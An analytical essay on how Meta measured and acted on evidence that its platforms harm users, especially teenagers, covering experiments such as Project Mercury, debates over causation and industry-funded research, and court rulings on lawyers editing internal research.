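In Myanmar, one Burmese speaker could have made a useful estimate of how often people saw hate speech by checking a random sample of 1,000 post views. A week would have been plenty of time, since former reviewers told Reuters that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day. If 1% of the views were of hate speech, the estimate would have been accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to tell a serious problem from a slight one. A second person could have looked for pages that posted the same material at the same time. Operators of AI agents can draw the same kind of random sample from the agents' logs.

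Acting on the estimate would have cost more, though not much by Facebook's standards. Reviewers earned roughly $850 to $1,000 a month, so wages for the 100 that Facebook eventually promised for Myanmar would be at most $1.2 million a year. At the same rates, a team of that size for each of 150 countries would cost about $180 million a year before management and contractors' fees, just over 1% of Facebook's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion.

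Béjar wanted a continuous survey of teenagers on Instagram, with results published every quarter. It would ask about specific harms in the past seven days, where in the app they happened, and what the person did next. He also proposed a button for unwanted contact, and figures on how many people give up at each step of making a report. Harms need to be measured separately because a combined figure can include many minor ones. In Ofcom's *Online harms survey*, more than three in four British internet users had met at least one harm in a four-week period, but the most common was spam email.

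The survey would also need the right comparison group. Instagram gave BEEF to a "holdout", a group of users from whom it had apparently withheld the well-being teams' changes for the first half of 2021. Comparing them with everyone else could show whether the safety work had helped. To learn whether the other teams' features were doing damage, Instagram would also have needed to withhold those features from a group of users, for longer than the usual test.

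Such a holdout costs money if the features are good for business, and it denies some users real improvements. For the rare harm in the table, two groups of 1.64 million are only about 0.3% of a billion users, but they are enough only if the company can recognise every case without a survey. That would often mean having software read private messages or keeping records of who seems to be in distress, and users may reasonably object to both. Surveys intrude less, but they involve asking 13-year-olds about sexual advances, and a company that asks should have help ready for those who say yes.

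Someone also has to be responsible for the result. Facebook already had a dashboard for TRIPS, and in November 2020 Béjar and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing bad experiences. According to Béjar, the company gave them more resources, which paid for BEEF, but did not adopt all their recommendations on regular measurement, reporting and goals.

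## Establishing that the system causes the harm

A company can know how many of its users are unhappy without knowing whether its product caused their unhappiness. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts against Meta and three other companies, cites evidence that using social media for three to six hours a day at ages 13 to 16 is associated with a 60% higher risk of "internalizing" problems, such as anxiety and depression, a year later.

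A figure like that can arise even if the apps do nothing. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a fifth of teenagers have serious trouble at home. Of these teenagers, 60% use social media heavily, compared with 25% of the others, and 40% become anxious, compared with 10% of the others. Then about 21% of heavy users become anxious but only 13.5% of everyone else. Heavy users have a 57% higher risk only because trouble at home leads to both heavy use and anxiety. Researchers can adjust for trouble at home if they have measured it, but a doubter can always name some other cause that they didn't measure.

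Comparing years instead of people has a similar weakness, because so much else changes at the same time. Australia has now banned under-16s from social media, but the ban won't settle the question by itself, since nobody can observe the same country without it. Nowak (2026) notes in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* that Australia introduced the ban without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents.

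Randomised experiments avoid both problems, but outsiders can run only some of them. They can pay people to quit a platform, or rearrange a feed through a browser extension, as Stray and colleagues did. Only the operator can change its phone app for a million randomly chosen users and follow them for a year.

Some harms don't need this kind of proof. If a stranger sends a 14-year-old an unwanted sexual message, the harm clearly happened on the platform, and the open question is whether a different design would have prevented it. The scientific dispute is mostly about depression, anxiety, loneliness and political hostility, which all have many other causes.

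### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure how the company's apps affected people. According to the plaintiffs' brief, they planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would work with the survey company Nielsen and combine survey answers with the apps' logs and usage data from people's phones to study well-being, polarization, news consumption and daily social contact. They thought the study's design was much better than that of outside research.

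The researchers began with pilot tests. According to a slide deck from September 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week had "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison" (measuring oneself against others). The plaintiffs do not say how many people took part or how much they improved. Meta then ended the project. The reason given in an internal document was "the existing media narrative around the company", which apparently meant that participants had read so much bad press about Facebook that they expected to feel better without it.

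Some people at Meta did not accept this. Nick Clegg, then its head of global policy, asked whether the company could really put the whole effect down to "media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the Nielsen study did show a causal impact on social comparison. A third worried that if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

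Meta disputes the plaintiffs' account of why the project ended. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because the methodology was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of using "cherry-picked quotes". Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports his reply and notes that the underlying documents were not public. Meta therefore confirms that it stopped the study, but the evidence for the pilot's result and the staff's remarks consists of quotations from those documents. The claim that Meta stopped because it disliked the result is the plaintiffs' allegation.

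Press reports also add some confusion. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, another version of the same Reuters story, reports that staff assured Clegg the findings were valid. The brief quotes Clegg's question but no such assurance.

The objection about expectations is serious. Both groups have read the same newspapers, but only one quits Facebook and knows that it has quit. Drug trials deal with this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo, but researchers have no equivalent for leaving Facebook.

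Meta could still have tested the objection by asking people beforehand how they expected to feel, then checking whether only those who expected to feel better did. The phone data it already planned to collect might also have shown changes in late-night use that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the company. Meta could also have altered the feed without telling people, as it did with emotional posts in 2012, though that would have raised the same problem of consent. These options all required more research, so the doubt about expectations justified redesigning the study but not abandoning it.

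In December 2020 US senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. The company answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety. The plaintiffs call this a lie and cite the pilot, which is weak support because nothing they quote from it singles out teenage girls. The answer is still hard to defend, because a correlation is much easier to find than a cause. In 2018 the company had already matched survey answers from 20,000 US users with their behaviour on Facebook to study problematic use, and it could have asked teenagers about depression in the same way.

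### Longer breaks from Facebook and Instagram

Outside researchers had already tried something similar. Allcott's *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* describes a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They reported higher well-being and became less polarised, but knew less about the news. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. A Meta data scientist may have had this experiment in mind when telling colleagues in December 2020 that a one-month break from Facebook had improved self-reported well-being.

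*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run with Meta's help before the 2020 presidential election. The experiment compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Leaving Facebook for the full period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person up about two percentiles. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations.

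The researchers assigned 27% of participants to the longer break. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025) gives the sample sizes as 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. With samples that large, chance alone would typically produce a gap between the groups of about 0.016 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.018 for Instagram. The Facebook result is therefore hard to dismiss as chance, and the Instagram result is somewhat less certain.

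The participants were unusual, though. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than two in a thousand ended up in the main sample. Those willing to quit for money may be those who would miss Facebook least. Both experiments also took place just before American elections, when Facebook may have been more upsetting than usual.

The average could also hide large differences between users. An improvement of 0.041 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 4% of users improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. Allcott and colleagues looked at subgroups and found that people over 35 drove the Facebook effect and women under 25 drove the Instagram effect. They rightly call this analysis exploratory, since anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a difference by chance.

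Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that experiments with short breaks probably understate the harm. Depression or extremism that built up over years is unlikely to disappear in a few weeks. Someone who quits also still lives among people who haven't quit, much as a non-smoker may work in an office full of smokers. These are good points, but participants' expectations could also lead the experiments to overstate the harm, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

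Meta placed invitations to the 2020 experiment in users' feeds between 31 August and 12 September, the same month as the Project Mercury slides. So around the time it was dropping the one-week Mercury pilot, the company was helping academics run a six-week experiment that also asked about depression and anxiety. That counts against the idea that Meta refused to let anyone investigate, although the public did not see the results until 2025.

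The larger experiment also suggests how big a useful pilot would have had to be. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.060 standard deviations requires about 4,400 people in each group. With 200 in each group, a pilot could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. If Mercury's pilot was small, Meta had a statistical reason to distrust it, but could have addressed that doubt by running the full study it had designed.

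### Changing the feed

Experiments in which people quit a platform measure the effect of the whole product, which no operator is likely to withdraw. An engineer needs to know whether a particular part, such as the way the feed ranks posts, does damage.

The best-known attempt to find out also took place around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Graham (2024), in *Is big tech harming society?*, points out that Meta funded the research, that several of its employees co-wrote the study, and that its president of global affairs celebrated the result.

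Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later showed that Facebook had emergency election measures running during the experiment, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually strict version of Facebook's algorithm. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* adds that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned these measures. The criticism limits how far the result applies, since the usual algorithm might have had worse effects, but it doesn't prove that the usual algorithm changed anyone's attitudes.

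Newer experiments have also found little or no effect. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes an experiment that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. The users' belief in false claims, trust in the media and polarization did not measurably change, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. Stray and colleagues' rankings also had only slight effects.

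Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) with chronological order. The ranking amplified emotional posts that attacked the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Readers also did not prefer the political posts it selected. This is good evidence that a system tuned for engagement can show people things they don't want, but the study measured immediate reactions, not lasting harm.

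In another experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching the algorithmic feed on moved users' views on some political questions to the right, but switching it off had no comparable effect. People had started following new accounts because of the algorithm and kept following them after it was switched off. If other platforms work the same way, researchers who turn a ranking off for three months may find no effect even though turning it on years earlier had one. An operator could avoid this problem by experimenting when it introduces a ranking and keeping a group of users who never get it.

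### The case for doubt

Many people who study teenagers think the evidence against social media is weak. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Odgers (2026) rejects the claim that digital technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness. Odgers cites an expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, which found "small effects and weak associations" between social media and health. Violence, stress at school and economic hardship predict teenagers' problems better than social media does. Odgers adds that deaths of parents from drug overdoses and firearms more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, the period when critics say social media worsened teenagers' mental health.

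Other sceptics go further. Ferguson (2026) writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* that time on social media has "basically zero" predictive value once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) argues that large studies have undercut what it calls a panic.

Removing technology may also hurt people. The researcher danah boyd has worked with Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) writes that tech use can't explain the problems of the teenagers who contact the helpline, and that some would lose an essential lifeline if adults took away their phones. This view is unlikely to come from loyalty to the industry, since boyd also calls Meta "unethical to the core".

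The two sides sometimes argue about nearly the same number. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, which sceptics often quote. The square root of 0.004 is about 0.063, so a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average. That is close in size to the effect of a long break from Facebook, although the two studies measure different things and the first shows only a correlation. Still, it would be reasonable to call either figure small, or to call it large if you were responsible for three billion users.

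A Meta researcher in 2020 could therefore have doubted in good faith that Instagram was causing a general decline in teenagers' mental health, as plenty of independent researchers still do. But to decide whether to intervene, Meta only needed to know whether its products made some users worse off and whether a change would help them. Odgers does not deny that there are harms online. The average effect could even be zero if a product helped 10% of teenagers and hurt another 10%, and the operator would then have good reason to find out who they are.

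### Who has to prove what

Critics reply that when companies are in doubt, they always seem to leave the product alone. A team can launch a feature after showing that it raises engagement, but an integrity team that wants it removed may have to prove that it does harm, which is much harder.

The complaint is partly unfair. Companies' evidence on engagement usually comes from randomised experiments, so it is often better than the evidence of harm. Some launch rules, such as the strict one in *Risk-aware product decisions*, also put the burden of proof on the people who want the change.

 

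People who object to a feature have to prove more than the team that launched it. The team has to show that people used the product more, but not that they were better off for it. Once the feature is live, it becomes the normal state of the product, and objectors have to measure an effect that is rarer and slower to appear than the increase in use that justified the launch.

An equal burden would mean weighing likely gains and losses in the same way for launches and removals. Operators would not have to remove every suspect feature, because people may value what they lose. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a feature causes some harm, and that the harm, if real, is twice as bad as losing the feature. The expected harm is then $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ times the loss from removal, so the operator should remove the feature, even though a scientist who wanted 95% confidence would correctly say that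 the harm is unproven.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that Meta's published research has applied unequal standards too. In one paper on well-being, its researchers counted a benefit as significant if the p-value was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large less than one time in ten. The 2020 election studies used a stricter standard. In one, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the well-being paper's threshold.

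This example is weaker than it looks. The correction was good practice, because researchers who test twenty outcomes should expect about one false alarm. The laxer standard in the well-being paper needs defending instead. Differences between a few papers by different teams also can't establish a company policy.

Meta discarded the Mercury pilot because press coverage might have influenced the result, yet it celebrated the feed experiment even though emergency measures might have influenced that result too. There are good reasons to trust a three-month experiment with outside academics more than a one-week pilot. But if the risk of contamination was serious enough to end one project, Meta should at least have mentioned it when welcoming the results of the other.

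At least one Meta employee favoured a lower standard of proof. The plaintiffs' brief quotes the employee, who thought it obvious that phones, selfies and photo editing were contributing to anxiety and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on imagined flaws in their appearance. The employee concluded that "we have to assume we are contributors / amplifiers". An operator that started from this assumption would still need experiments, but it would use them to find out which changes helped.

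### Industry ties in the research

An operator that cites scientific doubt is citing research its own industry helped produce. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or written papers with their employees.

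The researchers found industry ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. That 29-point difference explains the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Among the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules appeared to cover.

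Editors and reviewers had ties as well, including about a third of the academic editors and 30% of the 82 reviewers whom the journals named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only about one article in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble those who agreed to be named. But public records miss a lot of funding. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

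Their definition of a tie is so broad that a researcher who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee would count as tied in a study of Facebook. Most authors had no tie, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. The critics disclose some connections of their own. West, for instance, was on the staff of a project with a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money.

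Industry ties do not make a finding false. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested which subjects the tied studies covered, not whether their conclusions were more favourable to the industry. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. In mental health research, ties were about as common as in the whole sample, so the analysis gives no special reason to distrust sceptics about harm to teenagers. It also can't show whether money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers whose interests already suited the companies. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues depended on Meta's cooperation, but still found that people felt better without Meta's products.

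Researchers who work with the companies have objected to this line of criticism. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly reject a claim by other critics that the 2020 election studies gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. In *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026) recounts the complaints that followed the analysis of industry ties, which O'Connor co-wrote. Some academics found the comparison with tobacco unfair, and others vouched for their friends at Meta as good people and good researchers. According to O'Connor, none of these complaints challenged the count.

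Suspicion of industry money can also fall on the wrong people. After court documents in October 2026 described Meta's plans to discredit the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic of social media, some readers suspected his academic opponents. Odgers denies receiving research funding from Meta or being approached by it, and boyd, who has worked for other technology companies, denies any part in the plans. Unless evidence contradicts them, their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

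The same documents suggest that Meta's lawyers influenced internal research more directly. According to O'Connor, staff were frustrated that lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health. One staff member asked whether the legal department would approve a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". O'Connor is a critic of the company and quotes only fragments, so the full exchange might read differently.

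## Getting findings to people who can act

On 5 October 2021 Arturo Béjar emailed Instagram's survey results to the people best placed to act on them: Mark Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Most employees have to get a worrying finding past several layers of managers first, but Béjar knew the executives from his earlier job at Facebook, where he had product reviews with Zuckerberg and Sandberg every six months.

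Colleagues reviewed the analysis before Béjar sent it. He testified that Sandberg expressed sympathy about his daughter's experiences but offered no ideas, that Mosseri asked for a meeting, and that Zuckerberg never replied. He could not recall Zuckerberg ignoring him before. By his account, the executives did "essentially nothing" over the next two years.

Zuckerberg's silence is hard to interpret. Haugen testified to the Senate on the same day, and a chief executive in that position may avoid writing anything about harm. The email also overstated how many young teenagers received unwanted sexual advances, an error the researchers later corrected. Neither point would excuse ignoring the corrected figure. Mosseri, who ran Instagram, did reply, so Meta could no longer explain inaction on these harms by saying that its leaders hadn't heard about them.

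Meta denies that it failed to act. According to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Meta's lawyer told a federal jury that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public. Béjar told the same jury that Zuckerberg was not telling the truth when he denied putting profits over safety. This claim deserves less weight than Béjar's account of who answered his email, because it is his judgement of Zuckerberg's motives.

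Meta also attacked Béjar's reliability because he had deleted Signal messages. The judge refused to bar him from testifying as a sanction and called Meta's request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that she warned she might tell jurors to hold the deletions against the states' case.

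### Lessons lost between 2015 and 2019

A company can also lose a finding when the people who know it leave. When Béjar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, almost all of his earlier work was gone, including the tools that helped teenagers who were being bullied. He testified that the new team was talented and motivated, but that nobody on it knew the earlier work had existed.

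Some of the lost lessons were practical. Béjar's old team had learned that a teenager who asks for help needs support at that moment more than a ruling on the offending post. It had found that 90% of people whose posts drew a complaint said they hadn't meant to upset anyone, so telling them privately might be enough to change their behaviour. It had also decided to judge a support tool by asking users whether they got the help they needed. A team that has forgotten these lessons will tend to build little more than a form for reporting rule-breaking.

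Béjar attributes this to Meta staffing and rewarding whatever it measures. If Meta doesn't measure a tool's benefit, nobody has much reason to defend the tool once its builders have moved on. Béjar isn't a neutral judge of his own tools, and some of them may never have suited Instagram. But his successors couldn't have considered whether the tools were suitable if they didn't know about them.

### Two ideas from the Challenger disaster

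The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered two explanations for failures like these in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though engineers were worried about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan's first idea is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work in an organisation unintentionally hides information. Specialists understand only their own part, each layer of management condenses reports for the next, and senior people receive more paper than they can read. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument.

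The second idea is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign they once considered unacceptable. The booster design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they worked out how much the seals could tolerate and carried on. Later flights did more damage, and they accepted that too. Vaughan stressed that the engineers followed NASA's procedures throughout, which counts against the popular story of managers who knowingly broke the rules to stay on schedule.

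Structural secrecy explains what Béjar found in 2019 rather well. The old lessons had been lost through reorganisation and staff turnover, without anyone having to suppress them. It explains much less of what happened after October 2021, when Béjar had shown the executives the figures himself.

Normalization is harder to find in the record. It requires a standard from which people can drift, and according to Béjar, Instagram had no goal for reducing unwanted advances, let alone a limit. He also testified that many people at Meta defended such harms as a reflection of the "real world". That sounds like normalization, but it is a critic's paraphrase of what they said. The NASA engineers who worked on the seals had accepted the damage for years, whereas at Meta the researchers closest to the data raised the alarm. If anyone at Meta had got used to the harm, it was probably people further from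 the data.

Vaughan's ideas both describe information that goes missing without anyone hiding it. Several courts have examined evidence that Meta's lawyers removed information on purpose.

### Advice to "remove," "block" and "limit"

In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice from its opponents. Under the crime-fraud exception, the company loses that protection if it sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud. The District of Columbia, which is suing Meta over harm to teenagers, relied on this exception to obtain four documents that Meta had handed over and then demanded back.

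The documents were messages between Meta's researchers, written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and described them on 23 October 2025 in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In the first two, researchers passed on legal advice to remove the parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research, among other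 things.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause means only that a reasonable person could believe it, and in a footnote to the order she left open whether Meta actually did so. The messages are also researchers' second-hand accounts of what lawyers told them, though Williams noted that Meta did not challenge their accuracy. She rejected the District's other arguments, including a claim that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried research.

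A Meta spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Williams refused to reconsider and accused the company of using "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

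Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The court declined on 16 July 2026 because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have the orders withdrawn, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. That test is demanding, so the judges may have doubted Williams's ruling and still refused to intervene.

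### The federal rulings

A federal court in California considered the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. Field reported the ruling in January (*No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026), and Berman quotes its reasoning at length (*An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). The plaintiffs argued that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to tamper with evidence. The court agreed that a company could lose its privilege over such advice, but found that nobody had destroyed anything.

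The first two documents were about changing the wording of a proposal for a study called MYST, and one researcher wrote that the wording "ultimately" stayed the same. The third was about redesigning the same study. The fourth was the only one in which the court found that lawyers had suggested edits to a set of slides that then changed. In every case Meta confirmed that it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice, so the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones. The court ordered Meta to hand over the versions and left the plaintiffs free to try again if the old ones did not exist. It also noted that it was applying different law from the D.C. court.

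The state attorneys general repeated the argument in a dispute over a slide deck and lost again. In an order unsealed in June, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ruled that the messages were privileged but told Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

These rulings support Meta's denial that it destroyed findings, at least for these documents. They don't settle whether the findings reached anyone with the power to act. A plaintiffs' lawyer can retrieve the old version of a slide from an archive and compare it with the new one, but the executive at the meeting sees only the new one and doesn't know an older version exists.

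### Slides for the head of Instagram

On 25 August 2026, during the states' trial against Meta, the public learned what had happened to one set of slides. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, overruled the magistrate and released an entire chat from 7 July 2023. The chat is probably the fourth document in the D.C. case, since the date and subject match. According to MLex (2026), she held that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which the privilege doesn't cover. She did not rely on the crime-fraud exception. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that four days earlier she had said she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice.

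In the chat, Instagram's well-being team was preparing slides for Mosseri and for Max Eulenstein, Instagram's head of product. At least six lawyers were editing them. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the rate adults did, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it.

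Francesco Fogu, a design director, wrote that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". Meagan Palatino, another member of the team, guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. Palatino also pasted in a company lawyer's instruction to have the deck "buttoned up" so that it created no "litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam".

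Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me". He said that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, and that legal review was meant to give executives the best information possible. He may well have been telling the truth, because an executive may not know that his staff filter what he sees. He added that he wasn't surprised people were careful about what reached his desk.

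Meta's best answer came from Fogu, who testified that when the lawyers removed something from the beginning of the deck, the team made sure to include it later. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. If he is right, the warning got through despite the edits. Readers of both versions could check whether the figures reappeared. But Fogu was a guarded witness who said that "worried" and "caring deeply" meant the same thing, and in 2023 he had thought the edits might matter.

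Structural secrecy doesn't fully explain this kind of loss, since the lawyers could see exactly what they were removing. Vaughan's other idea may fit the lawyers better than it fitted the researchers. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. Joke hats prove little about any one document, but they suggest that staff had come to see privilege as an everyday part of the job.

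### Sattizahn's testimony

Jason Sattizahn, who researched virtual reality at Meta, accuses the company of erasing data on child grooming and sexual harm. He testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025 and repeated the allegation afterwards in written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025). A Meta spokesperson had defended the company by citing privacy rules on information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn called Meta's responses "dishonest, at best".

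The privacy rules do exist, and a child's account of being groomed is sensitive personal information. But a company can delete the child's words and personal details and still keep an anonymous note that the incident happened. Whether Meta kept such notes matters more here than whether it was entitled to delete the recordings or transcripts.

Sattizahn worked at Meta for more than six years, so he can give first-hand evidence about how its lawyers dealt with researchers. His evidence on Instagram is weaker because he studied a different product. Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar all of his testimony but questioned whether it was relevant to a case about social media. A state judge in Los Angeles restricted his testimony in a similar case.

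### The notes on Jonathan Haidt

Meta's internal notes about the psychologist Jonathan Haidt became public on 23 October 2026. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, the company set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten* (De Bruyckere, 2026) dates the discussions to meetings on 7 and 8 March 2023, where staff talked about a "whisper strategy". During the same months, lawyers were advising researchers to change their work.

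O'Connor attributes the notes' release to the judge's rejection of Meta's privilege claims. This is plausible, because the judge had recently ordered Meta to re-examine 300 documents it was withholding as privileged, but that order doesn't by itself show why these notes were released.

The academics who came under suspicion, including Odgers and boyd, deny any part in this. One executive hoped to get "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write a "take-down piece". In *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) quotes Gelman as saying that nobody from Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Heer also found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. The notes are good evidence of what some people at Meta wanted academics to do, but not that any academic did it.

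O'Connor also lists Meta's plans to work with the US National Academies of Sciences on an assessment of social media and young people's mental health. Meta hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions", and if that failed, to work with another group and keep evaluations of its product features out of the study. Sceptics such as Odgers cite a report by a National Academies committee. Nothing on O'Connor's list shows that Meta influenced that report, but the committee's supporters now have to address whether it did.

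The plan to exclude product features matters most for an operator's ability to intervene, since engineers need evidence about particular features.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

There is an argument that the law encourages companies to stay ignorant of harm. Research on harm produces documents, and leaks and lawsuits make them public, so other companies do less research. Zuckerberg's 2021 remark about Apple's lack of such research follows the same logic, as does the fear that Project Mercury's results would leak. In the July 2023 chat, one employee explained the lawyers' edits as a way "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the Wall Street Journal's series.

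Many companies besides Meta worry about incriminating documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites an article for company lawyers on "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". This supports Meta's claim that such discussions are routine, but even routine advice can keep bad news from an executive.

A made-up example shows when a company is financially better off not studying a harm it may be causing. Suppose the company may face a lawsuit over the harm that would cost it 1 billion dollars if it lost. If it has never studied the harm, it has a 20% chance of losing. If a study finds harm and the company does nothing, the chance rises to 50%. If the study finds no harm, or the company fixes what it finds, the chance falls to 10%. The study is equally likely to find harm or not, and a fix costs $F$ million dollars in lost revenue.

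Without the study, the company's expected loss is 200 million dollars. If it does the study and fixes any harm it finds, its expected loss in millions of dollars is

$$0.5\,(100 + F) + 0.5 \times 100 = 100 + \frac{F}{2}.$$

So the study saves the company money only if the fix costs less than 200 million dollars. But once the company knew about the harm, it would pay up to 400 million for a fix, because doing nothing would cost it 500 million on average. If the fix costs 300 million, the company would fix the harm if it knew about it, but it is financially better off not finding out. This can happen even if nobody at the company is indifferent to the users, because each decision looks prudent to whoever is responsible for legal costs.

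Meta kept studying its users after 2021. The MYST study was under way in 2022 and 2023, and by July 2023 the well-being team could compare what teenagers and adults were seeing. But control of the research seems to have changed. MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025) notes that two former researchers told Congress about changes Meta made to its privilege policy after Haugen's leak. The documents released in October 2026 include staff's complaints about lawyers and discussions of which study questions were most likely to benefit the company. This evidence doesn't show whether Meta did fewer studies overall, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the proposal, leaving no record of the idea.

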